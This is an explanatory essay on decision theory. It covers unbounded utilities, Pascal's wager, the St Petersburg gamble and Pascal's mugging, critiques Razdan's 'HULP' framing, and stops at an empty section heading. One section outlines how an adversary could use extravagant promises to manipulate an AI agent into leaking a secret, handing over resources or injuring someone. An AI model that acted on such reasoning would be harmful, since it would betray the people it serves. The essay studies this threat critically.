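# Why an expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utilities takes a high-utility, low-probability (HULP) gamble at any finite cost

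## The choice between a HULP action and walking away

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. This is close to common sense for most decisions, but much less so for gambles that offer a tiny probability of an enormous reward.

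Suppose a stranger asks the treasurer of a small charity for this year's whole budget, which would otherwise save 100 lives. He promises to use powers he cannot explain to save a trillion people if he gets the money. The treasurer puts the chance that he is honest at one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives saves 1,000 lives on average, ten times as many as the charity would save. If the treasurer counts every life equally and chooses the option that saves the most lives on average, she hands over the money. If the budget could have saved 5,000 lives instead, the stranger would only have to promise to save ten trillion people, provided she found the larger promise no harder to believe.

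### Outcomes, probabilities and utilities

An outcome is one of the ways things may turn out after a choice, in enough detail to include everything that matters to the agent. Its probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the agent takes it to be, and its utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an option with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ has

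EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In *Expected Utility Maximization*, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian (2024) describe an ordinary choice, in which a donor can give a fixed sum to one of two charities. Charity A will treat one patient and is certain to save their life. Charity B will give an existing drug to 1,000 people, with a 1% chance that it works against a new strain of their disease and saves them all. If each life has a utility of 1, giving to Charity A has an expected utility of 1 × 1 = 1, and giving to Charity B has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10, so an expected-utility maximiser gives to Charity B. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian point out that the 10 is not a forecast, since Charity B has a 99% chance of saving nobody.

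The stranger's offer involves the same calculation with more extreme numbers. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guest essay on the same website, describes the steps in between. A Charity C with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves 10 people in expectation, and so does a Charity Z with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people. An agent who accepts the arithmetic for Charity B needs a further reason to reject it for Charity Z.

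Utility here measures how much a chance of an outcome adds to an option, not pleasure or money. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) explains that an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as one of utility 3 because a 1/4 chance of the first adds as much to an option as a 1/2 chance of the second. A claim about how large a utility is, then, is partly a claim about which gambles the agent would accept.

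### Why "zero" is a convention

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which doesn't change how hot anything is. Likewise, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

Paying the stranger is worth 900 more than keeping the money, whichever outcome the treasurer sets as zero. If zero means that nobody is saved, keeping the money is worth 100 and paying is worth 1,000. If zero means that the charity spends its budget as planned, keeping the money is worth 0 and paying is worth 900, which is 1,000 minus the 100 lives the budget would have saved.

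So calling the walk-away option "zero" does no harm as long as its value is finite. No change of scale could bring an infinite value down to zero. If walking away has value w, and the gamble costs c and offers a reward R with probability p, the agent takes the gamble when pR − c is greater than w, or equivalently when R is greater than (w + c)/p. This threshold is finite for any finite w and c and any positive p, so a large enough reward will exceed it.

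The assumption that walking away has only one outcome is harder to justify, because a person who turns the stranger down still faces an uncertain future that includes remote chances of vast rewards.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A very large utility is finite, so an agent can assign a utility of 10²⁷ to an outcome and still have an upper limit on its utilities, such as 10³⁰.

An unbounded utility function assigns every outcome a finite utility but has no upper limit on those utilities. In Goodsell's formulation, for every probability, however small, some outcome is good enough that this chance of it outweighs a certainty of utility 1. The smaller the probability, the better the outcome has to be.

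A single outcome of infinite utility outweighs the sure thing at every positive probability, so there is no need to pick a different outcome for each probability. The usual example is Pascal's wager, in which eternal life with God has infinite value, so any chance of it is enough to justify belief. Ordinary expected utility theory cannot include such an outcome unless it is extended, because its utilities are real numbers and infinity is not a real number.

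An option can have infinite expected utility even if none of its possible outcomes is infinitely good. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives a utility of 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible prize is finite, but each adds 1 to the expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8, and so on), so the sum grows without limit.

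An unbounded utility function does not by itself produce an option of infinite expected utility. As Goodsell notes, an option with finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, has finite expected utility. The stranger's offer, for example, is worth 1,000 lives to the treasurer.

### Why a utility function might have no upper limit

Money is a poor reason for having an unbounded utility function. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, and the value of further ducats may well level off. It is harder to say that the value of further happy lives levels off. If every happy life counts for as much as the one before, and there is no limit to how many people there could be, then an outcome's utility has no limit. The same goes for the length of a single happy life. Utility can be unbounded even if each life counts for less than the last.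 Goodsell points out that it would still have no upper limit if it rose only with the square root of the number of happy lives, so that a hundred times as many lives were worth ten times as much.

None of this is part of expected utility theory. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian think that saving ten lives is ten times as important as saving one, but they add that this claim about value goes beyond the formal theory.

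Goodsell also repeats an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that a limit would have absurd results. Suppose the value of happy lives does have a limit, and that *n* such lives come so close to it that the remaining room is worth less than a chocolate bar. Compare two gambles on a fair coin:

- On heads there is a world with one happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar. On tails there is a world in which 100*n* people are born, all but *n* of them die painlessly as babies, and the survivors live happily.
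- On heads there is the same happy person without the chocolate bar. On tails all 100*n* people live happily.

An expected-utility maximiser with this limit takes the gamble with the chocolate bar, because it values the other 99*n* lives less than the chocolate. Goodsell calls this ridiculous, and it is hard to defend as a claim about what is worth caring about. The objection has less force for someone building an agent, who is choosing its preferences and might accept odd ones that only appear close to the limit.

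The standard example of an artificial agent with unbounded utility is a paperclip maximiser. Vipul Razdan writes in *Bounding the Long Tail* (2026) that it is not obviously irrational for an AI with the goal of maximising paperclip production to value each additional paperclip without ever reaching saturation. But an agent can always prefer more paperclips and still have a bounded utility function. If *n* paperclips have a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, for example, more is always better but the total never reaches 1. Utility is unbounded if each extra paperclip adds as much as the last, which is the simplest way to write down such a goal and probably the one most people have in mind.

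### The HULP decision problem

Razdan's paper is about offers like the stranger's, which Razdan calls "High Utility, Low Probability", or HULP. The label appears to be Razdan's own, but the puzzles it covers are old. Pascal's wager dates from 1670, and Nicolas Bernoulli described the St Petersburg gamble in a letter of 1713.

*Bounding the Long Tail* appeared on engrXiv, an engineering preprint server, on 7 January 2026. It was later published through a conference, although its engrXiv page now has a notice of journal publication, with a link to the online library of the engineering association IEEE. Amity University's *Program Schedule* for the 5th International Conference on Innovative Practices in Technology and Management, in Noida, India, lists Razdan's talk for 19 February 2026, and the conference's record number matches the one in the link. Razdan reports no experiments and proves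 no theorems. The paper is useful because it presents an old problem as one of agent design, briefly enough for a reader to check each step.

Razdan defines a HULP decision problem as one with at least two options, walking away and a HULP action. Walking away has a single outcome, with zero utility. The HULP action has at least one outcome with infinite or arbitrarily high utility and a correspondingly low probability. Razdan infers that the HULP action has infinite or unbounded expected utility while walking away has zero, and concludes that an expected-utility maximiser must choose the HULP action "regardless of any finite cost attached to it". Most of the paper is about adversaries who might use such offers to steer an artificial agent, and a remedy in which the agent ignores probabilities below a threshold.

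The definition runs together three situations:

- In the infinite-outcome case, as in Pascal's wager, one outcome has infinite utility.
- In the divergent case, as in the St Petersburg gamble, every outcome is finite but the expected utility sums to infinity.
- In the promise case, there is one finite reward, and whoever makes the offer can set it as high as he likes. The stranger's offer is of this kind, and its usual name is Pascal's mugging.

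Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, also treat infinite payoffs separately from unbounded ones.

The separation matters because "any finite cost" means different things in different cases. In the infinite-outcome and divergent cases, a single option is worth more than every finite cost. In the promise case, each promise has a finite limit on the cost it justifies, but for any given cost, a large enough promise outweighs it. The treasurer should refuse to give up 1,001 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion, and the stranger would have to promise more. Philosophers call the corresponding view about value fanaticism. It holds that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some finite prize at that probability is better.

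The words "correspondingly low" also leave a gap in the definition. For example, a gamble might yield 2ⁿ units of utility with probability 1/4ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and otherwise nothing. Its prizes have no upper limit and their probabilities shrink towards zero, which seems to be all that Razdan requires. Yet its expected utility is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so an expected-utility maximiser would give up at most 1 unit of utility to play. For the expected utility to be infinite, the prizes must grow fast enough to make up for the fall in probability.

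### The argument in four premises

With that gap filled, the argument is as follows.

1. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, and every outcome with a positive probability counts towards the sum, however small the probability.
2. The agent's utilities have no upper limit, either because the finite ones go on for ever or because some outcome has infinite utility, and this is compatible with the axioms that support expected utility theory.
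3. The HULP action has infinite expected utility, or else whoever makes the offer can raise its expected utility above any finite figure by promising more.
4. The walk-away option has a finite expected utility, which one may set at zero.

Conclusion: whatever finite cost comes with the HULP action, the agent takes it (in the promise case, once the promise is large enough).

The last step is to subtract the HULP action's finite cost from its expected utility. If that expected utility is infinite, or if somebody can raise it at will, the result can still exceed the finite value of walking away, however large the cost. The third premise is possible only if utilities have no upper limit, because if no outcome were worth more than some maximum M, no option could have an expected utility above M.

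According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded that it is irrational to have unbounded utilities, while others allow them and rank options like the St Petersburg gamble by new methods that don't assign a numerical expected value. The second group cannot accept the first premise as it stands, because they have no numerical expected value to maximise for those options.

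The other disputed points depend more on the agent and its circumstances. A designer can make an artificial agent treat a probability of one in a billion as zero, so for such an agent the first premise is partly a design decision. Whether the stranger can raise the value of his offer at will depends on what the treasurer believes about strangers. If she divides her probability that he will keep his promise by ten each time he multiplies the promise by ten, the expected value of his offer never exceeds 1,000 lives. Walking away has a finite value only if nothing that might happen to her later, such as an offer from a more honest stranger, makes that value infinite.

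## The derivation in its three forms

The infinite-outcome, divergent and promise cases need separate proofs because the last step of the argument, subtracting a finite cost, works differently in each. Below, c is the cost in units of utility, declining the gamble has utility 0, and an agent who accepts loses c whether or not any reward arrives.

### An infinite reward

Blaise Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everybody has to bet one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the best-known version of his argument as a table, in which f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers:

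| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the agent's probability that God exists. The calculation treats infinity as a number with two rules. Adding any real number to ∞ gives ∞, and multiplying ∞ by any positive real number gives ∞. So

EU(wager for God) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EU(wager against God) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite.

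A finite cost does not change the expected utility of wagering for God. If the wager also means giving up pleasures worth c, its expected utility is ∞ − c, which is still ∞. Pascal makes the same point when he writes that "what you stake is finite".

He worked up to this from smaller rewards. At even odds, he wrote, a person might stake one life to win two, and would be foolish not to stake it to win three. Half of three lives is one and a half, which is more than the one life at stake. When the reward is an eternity of happiness, the argument is as strong at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ as at 9 in 10, so it doesn't depend on the "low probability" in Razdan's label.

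Pascal's argument fails if p is exactly zero. By the usual convention ∞ × 0 = 0, so a strict atheist compares only f₁ with f₃, and the argument doesn't show that f₁ is larger. The argument also requires p to be an ordinary real number, since an infinitesimal probability, one above zero but below every positive real number, would not be enough.

The weak point is the use of infinity as a utility. Some critics doubt that the idea makes sense, and others think a human being could get only finite enjoyment from an infinite reward. The arithmetic is also crude. Because ∞ − c = ∞, wagering for God at a cost of a million has the same expected utility as wagering for God at no cost, although the cheaper wager is plainly better. (The same rule makes it as good to toss a coin and wager for God only on heads.)

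Beckstead and Thomas give a proof that avoids this arithmetic. The infinite reward is better than any finite reward y, so the agent should like a probability p of the infinite reward at least as much as the same probability of y. If finite utilities have no upper limit, some y is worth more than c/p, and a probability p of that y is worth more than c. The chance of the infinite reward is then worth more than c as well. Unlike Pascal's own calculation, this proof requires finite utilities to be unbounded.

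### One gamble with no largest prize

The St Petersburg gamble yields 2ⁿ units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The most direct proof that a maximiser takes it at any finite cost c is that its expected utility is infinite and remains infinite after subtracting c. Beckstead and Thomas call this reasoning "a bit quick", because expected utility theory arguably applies only to options whose expected utility is finite.

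They prefer an argument that Alan Hájek and Harris Nover made in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). It compares the gamble with shorter versions of itself:

1. Take any finite cost c and choose a whole number N greater than c.
2. Cut the gamble off after N tosses, so that the player gets nothing if the coin has not landed heads by then. This shorter gamble has N possible prizes, each of which adds 1 to its expected utility, so it is worth N.
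3. Paying c for the shorter gamble is worth N − c. This is more than 0, so it is better than walking away.
4. The full gamble pays the same as the shorter one if heads comes within N tosses. If heads comes later, the full gamble pays at least 2ᴺ⁺¹ and the shorter one pays nothing. By dominance, the full gamble is better at the same cost.
5. So paying c for the full gamble is better than walking away.

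If c is 1,000, for example, N can be 1,001. The agent would give up 1,000 units for the gamble even though it gets back more than it gave up only if the first nine tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 512.

This proof applies expected utility theory only to a gamble with finitely many outcomes, uses dominance for the rest of the argument, and never uses the number infinity. Decision theorists who refuse to give the St Petersburg gamble a numerical expected value can therefore still accept all five steps.

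Dominance is a substantial assumption, though. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a result by Terrence Fine that any finite value for the St Petersburg gamble is consistent with the standard axioms of decision theory. An agent could therefore value it at 5. But that agent would value the ten-toss version at 10, and so would prefer it to the full gamble even though it never yields more and sometimes yields less. It is hard to see why anyone would want such preferences.

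Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what the gamble is worth if it is worth more than every finite amount. They imagine Lin, who plays for money and values every dollar equally. Suppose Lin owns something worth more to her than any sum of money, such as a priceless artwork. She should not swap it for the gamble, because the gamble is sure to pay a finite sum, which she would value less. The gamble is therefore worth more than every finite prize and less than anything better than all of those prizes. No certain outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble, so it has no fair price, and any finite price is a bargain for Lin.

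This separates the St Petersburg gamble from Pascal's wager, although the usual arithmetic gives both the value ∞. The philosopher Toby Ord separates them differently in *Evaluating the Infinite*, using the hyperreals, a number system with infinite numbers of different sizes. His method gives the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value, but a smaller one than that of any positive real chance of the eternity Pascal has in mind. Russell and Isaacs would reject this value for the gamble, because a certain outcome with exactly that utility would be better than every prize in the gamble, and so by dominance better than the gamble itself. Their objection seems right to the extent that one accepts dominance, but the dispute does not affect the agent's choice at a finite cost c, because the gamble is worth more than c on both accounts.

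The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* presents the puzzle as a clash between three claims: it is rational to pay more than any finite amount, the player knows that the winnings will be finite, and it is irrational to knowingly pay more than one will receive. The clash does not arise at a finite cost, because the agent does not knowingly overpay. An agent that pays 1,000 knows that it will probably get back less, but one of the larger prizes might come up.

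A more practical objection is that nobody could honour the offer. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. If the bank holds 2⁴⁰ dollars (about 1.1 trillion) and pays out everything it has when the prize would be larger, the gamble is worth only 41 dollars to someone like Lin. The encyclopedia's entry replies that the bank need not hold the money in advance, since it can raise whatever finite sum it owes after the coin has landed. That helps only if there is no limit to what it could raise. The entry's better reply is that the prizes need not be money, and could be days in heaven, for instance. The agent then has to believe in an unlimited supply of happy days, which is strange but coherent.

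### One finite promise

The promise case involves a single finite reward R, which the agent expects to receive with probability p. If the promise is honest the agent ends up with R − c, and otherwise with −c, so

EU(pay) = p × (R − c) + (1 − p) × (−c) = pR − c.

Razdan gives the same formula in different notation, treating the cost as an undesirable outcome with negative utility. Taking the gamble is better than declining it when the reward R exceeds c/p. If p is 10⁻²⁰ and c is 10⁶, any reward above 10²⁶ is enough. At exactly 10²⁶ the agent is indifferent, and for a promised reward of 10²⁷ it will accept a cost of up to 10⁷.

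The calculation uses ordinary expected utility theory, with two outcomes and finite numbers. Objections to infinite utilities, or doubts about dominance reasoning for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, are therefore no reason to reject it. It requires a utility function with no upper limit and a probability that does not fall too fast as the promised utility grows.

### A gamble for every cost, or one gamble for all of them

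In the promise case, for any finite cost there is some promised payoff large enough to make the gamble worth taking, but a higher cost may require a larger promise. The St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's wager are each worth taking at any finite cost without changing the payoffs.

With G for a gamble, the promise case supports only the first of these claims, and the other two cases support both:

- for every c there is some G such that G at cost c is better than walking away;
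- there is some G such that, for every c, G at cost c is better than walking away.

The two claims use the same words in a different order, and the second is stronger. If one key opens every lock, then every lock has a key, but every lock can have a key without there being a master key. Razdan's conclusion is the stronger claim, and no single promise makes it true. The definition of fanaticism in *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the weaker order, because the size of the prize can depend on the probability and on the sure good it has to beat.

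In a negotiation, it matters whether the reward or the cost is fixed first. If the stranger has to name his reward first, the agent can refuse costs that are too high for it. Once he has promised 10²⁷, for example, it can refuse any request for more than 10⁷. If he can name the reward after the cost is fixed, he can always promise enough. The order makes no difference with the St Petersburg gamble, because no finite cost is too high.

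The difference also affects how the agent responds to evidence. An agent that would give up 10⁶ for a promise of 10²⁷ will refuse once its probability that the promise is honest falls below 10⁻²¹, so good evidence of fraud can change its mind. Such evidence doesn't change its mind when it is offered a probability p of playing the St Petersburg gamble. However small p is, the agent can cut the gamble off at some N greater than c/p, and a probability p of even this shorter gamble is worth more than c. Likewise, Beckstead and Thomas note that only definitive evidence that an infinite reward is impossible would persuade such an agent to take a finite one instead.

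The agent's preferences are the same here, and only the offer differs. Beckstead and Thomas build a single gamble from the preferences that make an agent accept promises of large rewards. A fanatical agent prefers a 1/2 chance of utility 3 to a certain reward of utility 1. It also prefers a 1/4 chance of 13 to a certain 3, a 1/8 chance of 105 to a certain 13, and so on without end. The combined gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 3, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105, and so on. By dominance, it is at least as good as any one of these chances alone, and each of them is better than getting the previous reward for certain. Since the rewards have no upper limit, the gamble is worth more than any finite cost.

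An agent that has a maximum price for each single promise may therefore have no maximum price for a gamble made of many promises. A designer who tested the agent only on single promises would not have seen this.

### When large prizes are not enough

A gamble with unlimited prizes can still have a finite expected utility, as in the earlier example with probabilities of 1/4ⁿ. That gamble usually pays nothing. Tripling the probabilities to 3/4ⁿ makes them add up to 1, so the player always wins something, but the expected utility only rises from 1 to 3.

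The prizes are as large as those of the St Petersburg gamble, but the large ones are much rarer. The prize of 1,024 has a probability of about 1 in 350,000, compared with 1 in 1,024 in the St Petersburg gamble.

In gambles of this sort, each prize is a fixed multiple of the last and each probability a fixed fraction of the last, and the product of that multiple and that fraction determines whether the expected utility is finite. If the prizes double and each probability is a quarter of the last, each term in the sum is half the one before, and the total is finite. If the prizes double and the probabilities halve, as in the St Petersburg gamble, the terms stay the same size and the total grows without limit.

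The St Petersburg gamble is close to the borderline between infinite and finite expected utility. Suppose the prize of 2ⁿ has probability 1/(n × 2ⁿ), and the agent otherwise gets nothing. The terms are then 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum still grows past every finite number, so the truncation argument works as before. If the probabilities are instead 1/(n² × 2ⁿ), the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum is only about 1.64. Whether the agent takes the gamble at every finite cost can therefore depend on small differences between tiny probabilities, and it is hard to imagine how an agent could estimate those probabilities that precisely.

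Nicolas Bernoulli's letter of 1713 already contained gambles of both kinds. He asked the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a game in which someone rolls a die until it shows a six, and the prize depends on the number of rolls. The prizes might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 coins, or 1, 3, 9, 27, or they might be the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 or the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64. Montmort replied that these problems were not difficult and only required summing the series. He was right about the squares and cubes, whose prizes have no upper limit but average 66 and 1,086 coins. The series for the doubling and tripling prizes have no finite sum.

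Whether a gamble has infinite expected utility also depends on how the agent values the prizes. Razdan describes the St Petersburg lottery as having an infinite expected dollar payout, but that is not enough to make it a HULP action. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér considered a player for whom the value of money is the square root of the amount. This utility function has no upper limit. In Cramér's version of the game, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the player's expected utility is

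1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + …,

or about 1.71, as much as the player would get from 2.9 coins for certain. (The encyclopedia's entry gives 2.9 as the expected utility itself, but that is its equivalent in coins.) Utility that rises with the logarithm of money has no upper limit either, and a table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that for such a player the standard game is worth 4 dollars.

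Larger prizes bring the problem back. The player with logarithmic utility would give up any finite amount of utility to play a game with prizes of $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, with the number of zeros doubling each time. The economist Karl Menger made the general point in 1934, and philosophers now usually state the prizes in units of utility to avoid the issue.

### Repairing the definition

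These examples show what is wrong with Razdan's formal definition of a HULP action, which requires the action to have an outcome o with utility U(o) → ∞ and probability P(o) → 0. The arrows describe sequences of numbers, but a single outcome has only one utility and one probability. Razdan's alternative, "arbitrarily large", has the same problem, because any particular finite utility is smaller than some other one.

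The infinite-outcome case is easy to repair. The action must have an outcome with infinite utility and a positive probability, which need not be low.

The divergent case needs one action with an endless sequence of outcomes. It is not enough for their utilities to grow without limit while their probabilities shrink towards zero, as the gamble worth 3 shows. The requirement has to be on the sum. For every finite number, adding up probability times utility over enough of the outcomes must give a larger total. (This assumes that the other outcomes are not so bad that they cancel the gain.)

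The promise case needs a family of actions, one for each reward the stranger might promise. For every finite cost c, there must be a single reward R whose probability, multiplied by R, is greater than c. The prizes of the St Petersburg gamble fail this test if the stranger offers them one at a time. A 1/2 chance of 2 is worth 1, and so is a 1/1,024 chance of 1,024, so an agent that may accept only one of the offers would never pay more than 1. The same prizes combined in one gamble are worth more than any finite cost.

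## Promises from an adversary, and how fast belief in them must fall

Someone who promises the agent a reward wants something in return, and he can make a large promise as easily as a small one. Whether he can get whatever he wants depends on how quickly the agent's belief that he will keep his promise falls as he promises more.

### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post about artificial intelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. He imagined a man who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out in digits.) Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. But he couldn't find a satisfactory fault in the expected-utility calculation, and he worried that an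 AI would follow it because it would have no instinct to dismiss the threat as absurd.

A threat works like a promise with the signs reversed. If refusing brings a probability p of a harm of size H, giving up c to avoid it is better when pH is greater than c. An agent is vulnerable to threats of this kind if its utilities have no lower limit, and to promises if they have no upper limit.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and asks for his wallet. He offers to bring back double its value the next day, then ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal still refuses. He might give a promise of 100 livres a 1 in 1,000 chance,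 but he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, or even to have that much money.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. He measures utility in happy days, with no upper limit, and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

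In *Counting on numbers*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Peter Baumann (2009) argues that the problem is that Pascal has to state his probability before he hears the reward. He compares this with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would play if they had to go first. In a second version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game with a division added, and it is more or less the game that Pascal plays with the mugger.

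The mugger asked Pascal about a single hypothesis, that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises. If Pascal gives this a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and hearing the promise does nothing to lower it, then he must give every promise at least that chance of coming true, however large it is. Keeping that probability to himself would not change it, so Pascal's answer isn't simply a blunder. He needs a reason to believe the mugger less once he has heard how much is promised.

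### What an exploiter could get

Razdan's argument about artificial agents has the same structure, except that the agent performs a harmful act instead of handing over a wallet. Suppose an agent guards a secret, and leaking it has a utility of −10⁶. If the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to a stranger being honest, and he promises a utility of 10²⁷, then the formula for a single promise, pR − c, gives a positive value, so the agent leaks the secret. The stranger never has to keep his promise, and he could use the same method to obtain the agent's resources or have it injure somebody.

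An adversary could also make such promises repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 strangers each promise the agent 10²⁷ units of utility if it gives up 10⁶, and each has an independent 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest. The agent expects to gain 10⁷ − 10⁶ = 9 × 10⁶ from each deal, or 9 × 10¹⁰ in total. But the probability that even one stranger keeps the promise is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the agent will almost certainly lose 10¹⁰ and get nothing.

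The agent would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ such offers for an even chance that at least one is honoured, which would take more than two trillion years at one offer a second. It therefore can't rely on the argument people often give for maximising expected utility, that gains and losses average out in the long run.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, describes an offer that the mugger can repeat until the agent is broke, and says that it looks like a money pump. Strictly, a money pump is a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that together leave it worse off whatever happens. Here, though, the agent has a remote chance of ending up far better off. It has not contradicted itself, and by its own standards every one of the 10,000 deals was good.

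If one stranger makes all 10,000 offers, and he keeps either all his promises or none, the loss is even more certain, with a probability of 1 − 10⁻²⁰. He has to make all the offers before the first delivery is due. Bostrom's mugger promises to deliver the next day, and when he fails to, Pascal will have some evidence that he doesn't keep his promises.

Another reason to refuse, suggested by a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, is that an agent known to pay would attract more muggers. A maximiser can account for this only by adding to the cost c. If the addition is finite, a larger promise will outweigh it.

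Razdan gives a theoretical argument that AI systems face this threat, and leaves testing agents against deceptive actors in simulated environments to future work.

### Three rates of disbelief

Razdan writes that by making the reward large enough the exploiter can always succeed. In the formula this is true, because p stays the same while R grows. But the agent may believe larger promises less. Let p(R) be its probability that the stranger will deliver a reward of utility R once he has promised it, and suppose that

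p(R) = k × R^−α,

where k is a positive constant and α says how fast belief falls. (The formula can only hold for rewards large enough to keep p(R) below 1.) A promise of R then has an expected value of p(R) × R = k × R^(1−α).

If α is less than 1, this value grows without limit as R grows, and some promise is large enough to justify any finite cost. The promise has to be greater than (c/k)^(1/(1−α)). For an act that costs 100, and with k equal to 10⁻⁹, it works out as follows:

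| α | The promise must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 (belief does not fall at all) | 10¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 10²² |
| 0.9 | 10¹¹⁰ |
| 1 or more | no promise is enough |

Raising α from 0 to 0.9 makes the necessary promise enormously larger, but this does not protect the maximiser, because the adversary only has to state a larger number.

If α is exactly 1, every promise has the same expected value, k. This is the case for the treasurer who divides her probability by ten whenever the stranger multiplies his promise by ten, and her k is 1,000 lives. She will give up anything worth less than 1,000 lives for a promise of any size, but nothing worth more, and she will do the same for the next stranger.

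If α is greater than 1, larger promises are worth less, so the stranger does best to promise something modest. When α is 2, for example, a promise ten times as large is worth a tenth as much.

An agent with α equal to 1 and a small k never treats a probability as zero, yet an adversary can't get much out of it with any single promise. So Razdan goes too far in claiming that the exploit works against any agent that doesn't treat extremely low probabilities as zero.

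*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes the same three cases and argues that belief should fall exactly in proportion to the reward. If it falls faster, the mugger can split his offer, asking for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once and making a small promise each time, which the agent finds easier to believe. The essay says that an agent that lowers its belief in proportion would treat both versions alike, but this seems wrong. If every promise is worth one dollar to the agent, it refuses to pay $20 for one promise but pays a penny 2,000 times. The remedy is probably to look at the running total. Two thousand small promises from the same stranger amount to one large promise, and the agent should be just as reluctant to believe that he will keep them all.

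A rule that works for one kind of promise may also fail for another. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a more careful Pascal. He says that the chance of the mugger delivering x days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)),

so that no promise is ever worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with a probability of 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he promises x days, he explains, she will have 2ˣ other people silently promise the same. The 2ˣ promises cancel the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's guess, so for large x each possible promise adds nearly a millionth of a day to the sum, and the sum has no limit. Pascal gives the story about the boss a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but it makes no difference, because dividing an infinite sum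 by a finite number leaves it infinite.

Pascal can avoid paying by replacing x with 2ˣ in his formula. The mugger fairly complains that Pascal is making up probabilities to save his wallet, since Pascal had no objection to the first formula until it cost him something. An agent can always avoid paying by adjusting its probabilities after each offer, but then they no longer represent how likely it thinks anything is. Pascal needs a reason for his belief to fall that he could have given before the mugger spoke.

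### Reasons to distrust a larger promise

Ordinary promises of money become less believable as they grow because few people have 20,000 livres, and fewer still have ten times as much. Pascal gives this reason when he doubts that the mugger has the money. But it applies only as long as the mugger's resources limit what he can deliver, and he says that his magic has no such limit. However unlikely the magic is, promising to use it more doesn't make it less likely.

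Liars may also be more likely than honest people to promise huge amounts. Razdan recommends that an artificial agent keep a "prior over 'malicious offer' hypotheses", a standing estimate of how often offers are fraudulent, and update it from experience. This is sensible, but experience alone won't make the probability of an honest offer low enough. An agent that has had a million such offers and never been paid might reasonably put the chance that the next one is honest at about one in a million, and the next stranger can offset that by promising a million times as much.

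The agent would do better to learn how honesty varies with the size of the promise. For α to equal 1, the ratio of strangers who can keep a promise of R to liars who make the same promise must fall as 1/R. Experience of frauds involving thousands or millions of dollars might suggest a pattern like this. But promises of 10²⁷ are far larger than any in that experience, and it is hard to see why a being who could give a reward of any size should be so much less inclined to offer the larger ones.

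### Huge numbers with short names

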